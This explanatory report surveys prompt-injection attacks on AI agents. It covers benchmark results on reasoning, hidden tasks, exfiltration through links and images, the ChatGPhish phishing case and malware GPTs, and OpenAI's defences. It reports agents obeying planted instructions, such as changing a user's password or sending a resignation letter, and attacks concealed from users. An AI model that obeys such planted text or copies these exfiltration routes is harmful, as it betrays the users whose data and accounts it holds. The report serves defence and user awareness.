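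Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work and travel. They replayed each task up to the moment the agent read a planted instruction, then let the agent continue several times from that point, with thinking on or off. This ensured that the runs they compared had started from the same material, which ordinary runs don't guarantee.

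The table gives their results and two other comparisons. The GPT-5.6 Terra figures are from *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases. The Claude figures are from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a reader's notes on an Anthropic system card, and are for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Every percentage is the success rate for a single attempt.

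| Model | Test | Thinking off, standard or low | Thinking on, extended or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AgentDojo, all four areas | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | AgentDojo, banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | AgentDojo, banking and messaging | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo, banking and messaging | 62% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | AgentDojo, banking | 6% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | AgentDyn | 19.4% | 17.6% |
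| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 0.39% | 0.43% |

No general rule fits these results. Thinking protected the two Qwen models, made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nemotron much easier to attack, and hardly affected the rest. The Terra result slightly favours more reasoning, but Yin and colleagues trained their attacking model against Terra at medium effort and did not retrain it for the other settings. An attacker who prepared for high effort might do better at that setting.

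### Noticing an instruction and deciding about it

Jia and colleagues also measured when the agent's decision was made. If every planted instruction either always worked or never worked, the outcome would be settled as soon as the agent read it. If each worked on half of its runs, everything would depend on what the agent wrote afterwards. Their measure, V, compares these two sources of variation:

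V = variance between starting points ÷ total variance

V is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it. Reasoning therefore reopened a decision that the model would otherwise have made almost at once. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled about a third of what was still open, and the first 70% a little under two thirds.

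This partly supports the argument that reasoning gives a model time to notice a planted instruction, but noticing it was not enough to ensure refusal. In the undecided banking cases, models discussed the instruction early on in most of the runs where they eventually obeyed it, and in nearly half of those where they refused.

The wording of the attack also mattered. AgentDojo's default attack presents the instruction as a message from the user, and thinking lowered its success rate against Qwen3-8B in banking from 60% to 38%. Thinking made less difference when the instruction openly told the agent to ignore its previous orders, lowering the rate from 36% to 29%. Jia and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters most when the model receives two requests that both look legitimate, but they have not tested this directly.

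Reasoning also does not seem to help models when their only task is to recognise attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared models at classifying prompts as attacks or harmless. Every model scored better without reasoning, on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. However, the models had only a small reasoning budget, and they were told to look for attacks, whereas an assistant summarising someone's mail has a different task.

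### One attempt and many

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. An attacker whose first email fails can send another with different wording, and usually loses nothing by trying.

If attempts were independent, as in the earlier estimate for retries in Deep Research, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort would rise from 17.6% for one attempt to about 86% over ten. Yin and colleagues measured 43.6% over ten attempts at high effort and 48.4% at low effort.

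The estimate is too high because attempts against the same task are not independent. Suppose attacks always succeed against one task in ten and never against the other nine. The success rate is then 10% after either one attempt or ten. If each attempt instead had an independent 10% chance of success against any task, ten attempts would succeed against about 65% of tasks. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, so nobody can reliably calculate the success rate after many attempts from the rate after one.

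According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injection attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports that when its successor, Opus 4.6, was tested in computer use with extended thinking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

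An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 people cares about the success rate of a single attempt. At 0.2%, they could expect about 20 successes if every recipient's assistant read the message. An attacker determined to get into one executive's mailbox cares instead about the success rate after many attempts.

Jia and colleagues also warn against relying on small differences. Thinking agents gave the same result on two runs of the same task in 65% to 94% of cases, compared with 90% to 99% for most models without thinking. In the travel tasks, comparing a single run of each setting would have reversed the apparent effect of thinking 14% of the time. The gap of 0.04 percentage points for Mythos Preview is therefore not evidence that thinking weakened it.

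### The newest commercial models

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resisted prompt injection far better than either older Opus model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the attacks succeeded 0.5% and 5.5% of the time. In a separate test of browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

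In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, published in September, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, although both come from Gray Swan tests that allow 15 attempts. Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's figures and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the two companies cannot have used exactly the same test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also points out that the rates describe success in test environments, not the chance that an attacker will break into a real account.

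These results don't separate the effect of reasoning from everything else that changed between models. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. That seems a better explanation than longer reasoning, because the reasoning setting made little difference for Terra, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

A more capable model does not always resist attacks better. *INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark, found that 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The average across all the models was 19.6%. Switching models may therefore change a user's risk far more than turning on Thinking.

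### What users can see of the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' full reasoning from users, according to Kumar and colleagues. Users may instead see a short summary, a list of steps they have to open, or an activity label such as "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after the hidden task in Check Point's demonstration.

A summary of the model's reasoning is most useful when the hidden task consists of reasoning. If a model spends 10,000 tokens on a puzzle in an article about Mars, an accurate summary should mention the puzzle. But a summary omits most of the text, and one as brief as "examined the article" would be true without revealing the puzzle. An activity label would not help, because the model opened only the page it needed. The clearest sign of the hidden task might be a long wait for a simple answer.

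When the hidden task is an action, a record of actions is more useful than the reasoning. In one of Jia and colleagues' banking cases, a planted instruction asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, but it had not mentioned a password or the planted text. It then changed the password, and did so again in all four runs continued from that point. A user reading the first half of the reasoning would have had no warning. The user would have learned of the problem from a "Changed password" label, but only after the change.

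Reasoning can mislead a reader even when it mentions an attack. Jia and colleagues gave two weaker models partial reasoning from the banking tasks, told them what the planted instruction was, and asked whether the agent would obey it. In nine of 33 cases where the agent was already certain to obey, both models rated this unlikely. The reasoning in seven of those nine openly discussed the instruction. A user who glances at a collapsed summary without knowing to look for an attack is in a much worse position.

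Users can't rely on the final answer to reveal an attack either. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent also concealed it from the user. Contestants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Operators can monitor the full reasoning that users never see, although OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

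## What the platform operators have changed

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra still followed about one in 500 of the instructions planted in the material it read. Users therefore also need protections that work even after an attacker has deceived the model.

Some of OpenAI's changes each closed one attack route. The company retired the shared package store, blocked name lookups from the sandbox, made ChatGPT reject the messages used in the maths-keyboard attack, withdrew the search option for shared chats and stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. OpenAI and its competitors have also made changes that apply to whole groups of attacks.

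| Change | Which of the five facts it alters | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the links an agent opens | Exit | Warnings about some harmless links |
| Lockdown Mode | Exit, and on personal accounts also reach | Deep Research, live browsing and other features |
| "Elevated Risk" labels | Visibility, before the user turns a feature on | Very little |
| Approval settings for connected apps | Reach and visibility | Interruptions |
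| Prompt links that wait for the user | Trigger | One key press |
| Workspace settings that can block outsiders' shared chats | Entry | Less convenient sharing |
| Retirement of custom GPTs | Entry | The GPTs people already use |
| Training against planted instructions | Trigger, by making it fail more often | Possibly some needless refusals |

### Which links ChatGPT opens by itself

OpenAI decided that giving an agent a list of trusted sites was not enough to stop it from sending data to a stranger's website, partly because trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, as Bing did in Tenable's attack. A strict list would also cause many false alarms, which the company says can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

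The check that OpenAI described in January 2026 looks at the exact address instead. If OpenAI's crawler has already recorded an address on the public web, that address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. The crawler would not have seen an address containing Ana's hotel and travel dates, so ChatGPT would have tried another site or warned her that the link might include information from her conversation.

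ChatGPT also asks users to approve some of the links in its answers. In an example on OpenAI's help page, someone who lives in London is looking for a car, and ChatGPT offers a link to a car search service. The link is useful, but it also reveals the user's home city to the service. A planted instruction could produce a similar link containing something more private.

Some website owners ask OpenAI not to index their sites, and users must then confirm before ChatGPT opens any link to those sites. A link to a harmless newspaper article can therefore trigger the same warning as a link to an attacker's server, which makes it harder for users to tell which warnings matter.

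OpenAI says its Safe Url mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, and either shows the user what ChatGPT is about to send or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Apps and programs inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that provides similar protection by detecting unexpected communication and asking for consent.

OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail before they reach Safe Url, because the model refuses. It gives no figures for how often Safe Url stops the rest.

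Safe Url probably works best when one request contains an obvious secret. It would be less effective against a series of harmless-looking requests, like the search queries in MosaicLeaks.

Google and Microsoft have closed similar exits in their own assistants, while xAI's Grok still had one open in August 2026.

### Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a stricter option for ChatGPT, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. It offered the mode to organisations first and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

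Lockdown Mode turns off features that could carry data out, so even an attack the model doesn't detect has fewer ways to send anything. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can then read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. Deep Research and agent mode stop working, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis. It may not show images in ordinary answers, and code written in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't connect to the internet.

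On personal accounts, the mode also blocks both live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps when either would conflict with its protections. It would have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed both Deep Research and a live request to the attacker's server.

Lockdown Mode would have been less certain to stop Check Point's cross-account attack. It would probably have kept ChatGPT out of the victim's mailbox, but it still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files. If that analysis ran in a sandbox connected to the shared package store, their contents might still have leaked. In September 2026 OpenAI also had to fix the preview flaw that let chat data out while Lockdown Mode was on.

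Willison (2026) calls the combination of private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and wrote of the mode, "This looks really good to me." The mode mainly removes the way to send data out. An instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data can never leave. Memory and conversation sharing work as before, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps its network access.

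Companies that use ChatGPT can choose which apps work in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them to consider who will see the result of each action. For example, an attacker can read a comment that ChatGPT adds to a public project, so commenting can leak data even if the app is trustworthy. Reading from a trusted app is less risky because it is less likely to leak data directly, but it can supply data that an attacker wants to send out through another app.

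A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This makes the mode easier to use, but users are most likely to turn it off when they need Deep Research or a connected app, the features that several of the attacks relied on.

OpenAI originally described the mode as unnecessary for most people and aimed it at users such as executives and security teams. The company seems to have become slightly more concerned about prompt injection since then. An earlier version of the help page, quoted by The Decoder, said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". By early December 2026 the page called it a known security risk.

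The "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI announced at the same time are a much weaker measure. They appear next to features such as internet access in Codex, where the settings page explains what the feature changes and when to use it. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it considers the feature safe enough. The labels help users decide whether to turn a feature on, but they provide no warning if an attack later uses it.

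### When ChatGPT asks before using an app

According to OpenAI, connected apps use "Allow low-risk actions" by default, unless the user's account, workspace, app or connection has a different setting.

Only the "Always ask" setting is meant to make ChatGPT ask before it reads anything. OpenAI's examples of riskier actions are mostly actions that change something, although it says that an action that could expose sensitive information may also need review. Under the default setting, ChatGPT therefore probably runs an ordinary mailbox search without asking. If Ana had kept the default, the stranger's instruction could have made ChatGPT look through her bookings before she saw anything.

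Unlike "Allow read actions", the default also lets ChatGPT make some changes without asking. "Allow read actions" would better protect someone who mainly wants ChatGPT to look things up, and someone worried about hidden searches would need "Always ask".

OpenAI lets some users set a permission for each connected account, so they can keep "Always ask" for their mailbox and a looser setting for a list of household tasks. But the approval card may include a button that approves the current action and all future low-risk ones from the same account, and for some personal accounts it also offers "Always allow". A user in a hurry can therefore permanently weaken the protection while approving one harmless request.

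An approval request comes before the access, unlike the "Talked to Gmail" label in Check Point's demonstration. But people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, someone who uses ChatGPT to update project records in Notion complains that it asks for approval every time. They always approve, and want a way to allow the same action in advance. This is one person's experience, but OpenAI gave much the same reason for avoiding too many link warnings.

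A person asked to approve 20 actions a day receives about 7,300 requests a year. If one of those comes from an attacker, and by then the person carefully reads only one request in ten, the attacker's request has a 90% chance of not being read carefully. Asking for approval of more actions could make this worse.

OpenAI says the card describes the app and the proposed action, but that may not be enough for a user to judge what prompted the request. If Ana had asked about her hotel booking, a request to search her mailbox would have looked normal. A card that also identified the web page or earlier message behind the request would help a careful user judge it, provided the application could trace the source reliably.

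"Always ask" is therefore most useful for a few sensitive accounts that ChatGPT rarely uses. For a task that someone repeats all day, a narrow standing permission may be safer than repeated approval prompts, because it leaves the person more attention for unusual requests.

Some protections don't need the user's attention. According to OpenAI, some connected sources restrict web access, and some prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories. Restricting web access makes it harder to send an app's data elsewhere, and blocking new memories makes it harder to use text in an app to create a lasting instruction. These restrictions also mean that ChatGPT sometimes can't combine two sources or remember something useful.

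Financial plugins have a stricter rule that requires the user to confirm each transaction in a process the financial company controls. A saved ChatGPT permission does not count. A planted instruction could still lead the model to propose a bad trade, but the model can't approve it for the user. Meta's support assistant lacked such an independent check when attackers used it to take over Instagram accounts.

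In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI also advises users to give agents narrow tasks and avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because a broad task makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. Narrow tasks are somewhat less convenient for the user, but unlike approval requests, they reduce the number of strangers' messages the agent reads.

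### Links that wait, and links that stay open

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each acted to stop prompt links from running before the user can read the prompt. There is no equivalent change for shared conversations. Under rules OpenAI published in October 2026, someone who shares a chat from a personal account can't restrict the link to particular people or give it an expiry date. Links created in company and university workspaces open only for members of the same workspace. Whether members can open chats shared from personal accounts depends on the workspace's settings.

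The shared page can include images and uploaded files as well as messages. A reader who continues the chat still gets a private copy that remains after the link is gone, and OpenAI does not explain whether the model treats the original user's messages in that copy as the reader's own.

Scheduled tasks have one extra protection. Once someone adopts a shared task, the creator can't change that person's copy. But the creator can put new instructions at the same link, so a friend who recommends the task may have checked a different version. It is therefore safer to read the instructions when adding a task.

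OpenAI says shared pages are "not intended for search-engine indexing", which reduces accidental exposure. Users can report unsafe links to OpenAI through a button on some pages or a general reporting form. Reporting can shorten an attack but can't protect the first visitors.

OpenAI also advises people to check that a link uses chatgpt.com and comes from a trusted sender. Checking the sender is useful, but checking the domain would not have caught the malware pages or Parameter's attack, which were on the real domain. OpenAI also describes the format a shared-task address should have, but the fake ChatGPT download notice used that format, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

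Claude puts a warning on shared chats, but attackers made the warning look like an endorsement by using the display name "Apple Support". DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai* says that links expire after 30 days and that other people can't see uploaded files. Expiry helps protect someone who forgets they shared a medical question. It would do little against malware campaigns, because one malicious Claude artifact received about 21,000 views before Anthropic removed it, and the attackers could easily make another.

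### From custom GPTs to plugins

OpenAI was already reviewing custom GPTs in November 2023, when Rehberger got a password-stealing GPT approved by changing its wording. Almost three years later, attackers were using a GPT called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the GPT sent people to a fake security check, which told them to run a Windows command. The command installed malware that could access their files, screen, webcam and microphone.

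This GPT's name looked like that of an official model. A fixed rule against names that resemble OpenAI's products might have caught it even if a reviewer had missed the purpose of its instructions. Attackers could easily evade such a rule by choosing a different name, but their page would then be less convincing.

OpenAI's limits on GPTs' access to memory and past chats don't protect someone who follows a GPT's advice to run malware on their own computer.

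The largest change is the retirement of custom GPTs in favour of plugins. This removes a place where strangers could hide instructions, but also takes away assistants that people rely on. Installing a plugin does not give it access to a user's account, because the user still has to authorise each app.

A plugin can still bring a stranger's instructions into a session with access to private data, so reviewing what makers publish will remain important. Plugins can include reusable instructions called skills, and The Hacker News reported on an audit of 3,984 skills from two collections. The audit found at least one critical security problem in 534 of them, or 13.4%, and about 1,467 had a flaw of any severity. The collections were not OpenAI's, and the flaws included careless password handling as well as malware, so the figures don't show how many ChatGPT plugins are malicious.

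### Training the model against an automated attacker

Restrictions on links and apps limit the damage after an attack succeeds. OpenAI also trains its models to ignore planted instructions, using a second model that looks for attacks. It described this method in December 2025 for the agent in its Atlas browser, and has since published a help-centre page on the browser's retirement.

The attacking model improves through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which it receives a reward when an attack works:

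1. The attacker writes an instruction that someone could hide in an email or web page.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it will read that text.
3. The attacker receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. It revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version.
5. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked, then starts another round.

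The automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's full reasoning. If an attack fails, that reasoning may show exactly where the agent flagged something as suspicious. The attacker can also pursue tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, while simpler tests often check only whether an agent produces certain words or makes one wrong tool call.

In one example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to write a letter of resignation. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the resignation to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI then used the attack to strengthen the agent and released a newly trained version to all Atlas users.

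The December account has no figures for how many attacks the new version resisted or how often it refused something the user wanted. GPT-6 Astra's much better results, which OpenAI attributes to similar training, suggest the method can work. But an automated attacker may miss approaches that people later discover, so OpenAI also planned to train on attacks seen in real use.

OpenAI has less confidence in filters that classify incoming text as an attack or harmless. It says these usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie without knowing the background. For example, a message that asks an employee to send a colleague's address to a staff directory might be fraudulent or normal.

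OpenAI doesn't expect training to end the problem. It compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C similarly warns that developers may never eliminate it, though OpenAI puts more emphasis on making attacks difficult and expensive. Better training will probably reduce the number of successful attacks, but it doesn't justify a user giving an agent access that its task doesn't require.

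### ChatGPhish and disputed reports

Outside researchers can find weaknesses that a company's own tests miss, but the company has to accept that what they report is a problem. In 2023, OpenAI marked Rehberger's report of a malicious GPT "Not Applicable". In spring 2026, it temporarily gave the same label to a report of ChatGPhish.

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes tests with instructions added to a public GitHub page and to an ordinary web page. When the researcher, Andi Ahmeti, asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, it did so correctly, then added a false alert about a new device on the account, with a link to a site he controlled. Another version of the alert contained a QR code, which moved the victim to a phone and so avoided protections on their computer.

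When ChatGPT summarised a web page, it also loaded the page's images automatically. From the image request, an attacker could learn the reader's IP address, their browser and the time of ChatGPT's answer. This might help the attacker confirm that a particular person had read the page, but Permiso did not demonstrate stealing a private conversation.

OpenAI's link check mainly looks for addresses that might contain a user's data. These image addresses contained none, though loading them revealed something about the reader. Permiso does not explain why ChatGPT treated them as safe. The crawler may already have recorded them, or the check may not have applied to this kind of summary.

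Permiso sent its first report through Bugcrowd on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that the report didn't have enough detail to reproduce the problem. On 1 May Permiso sent fuller instructions and screenshots, and OpenAI first called the report "Not Applicable", then marked it as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published its findings on 29 May.

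According to Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), Ahmeti tried to explain how his finding differed from the earlier report but got no answer, and the flaw had still not been fixed at publication.

OpenAI may have been right to treat Permiso's finding as a duplicate. Researchers had reported problems with images in ChatGPT's answers since 2023, but outsiders can't read the earlier report to compare the two. A reviewer could also reasonably have found Permiso's first report confusing, because its title claimed that the flaw led to XSS, the injection of code into a web page. Permiso's published tests did not demonstrate this, and the title of its second report dropped the claim.

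The duplicate label may mean OpenAI already knew about the problem, but users were still seeing a stranger's links in what looked like ChatGPT's own words. Expert Insights asked the company for comment for its article *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page*. None of these accounts includes an explanation from OpenAI or a date for a repair, so it is unclear whether the attack still works.

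OpenAI was much faster with Parameter's attack, which it reproduced in three days and fixed in eight. That flaw was more severe because it let a stranger's code act in a victim's account, whereas ChatGPhish still needed the victim to follow a link or scan a code. This explains some of the difference in speed, but not why Ahmeti's questions went unanswered.

Ahmeti told TechNadu that this was "not fundamentally a model problem" (*When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*). The model may always follow some planted instructions, but OpenAI controls how ChatGPT displays the result. It could label each link with the site it came from and stop loading images from pages that ChatGPT summarises. Users would lose some pictures and see more cluttered answers. Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts a week after Permiso published its findings,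 may block the images and the QR code, but a false alert with an ordinary link could still appear in a summary of a stored page.
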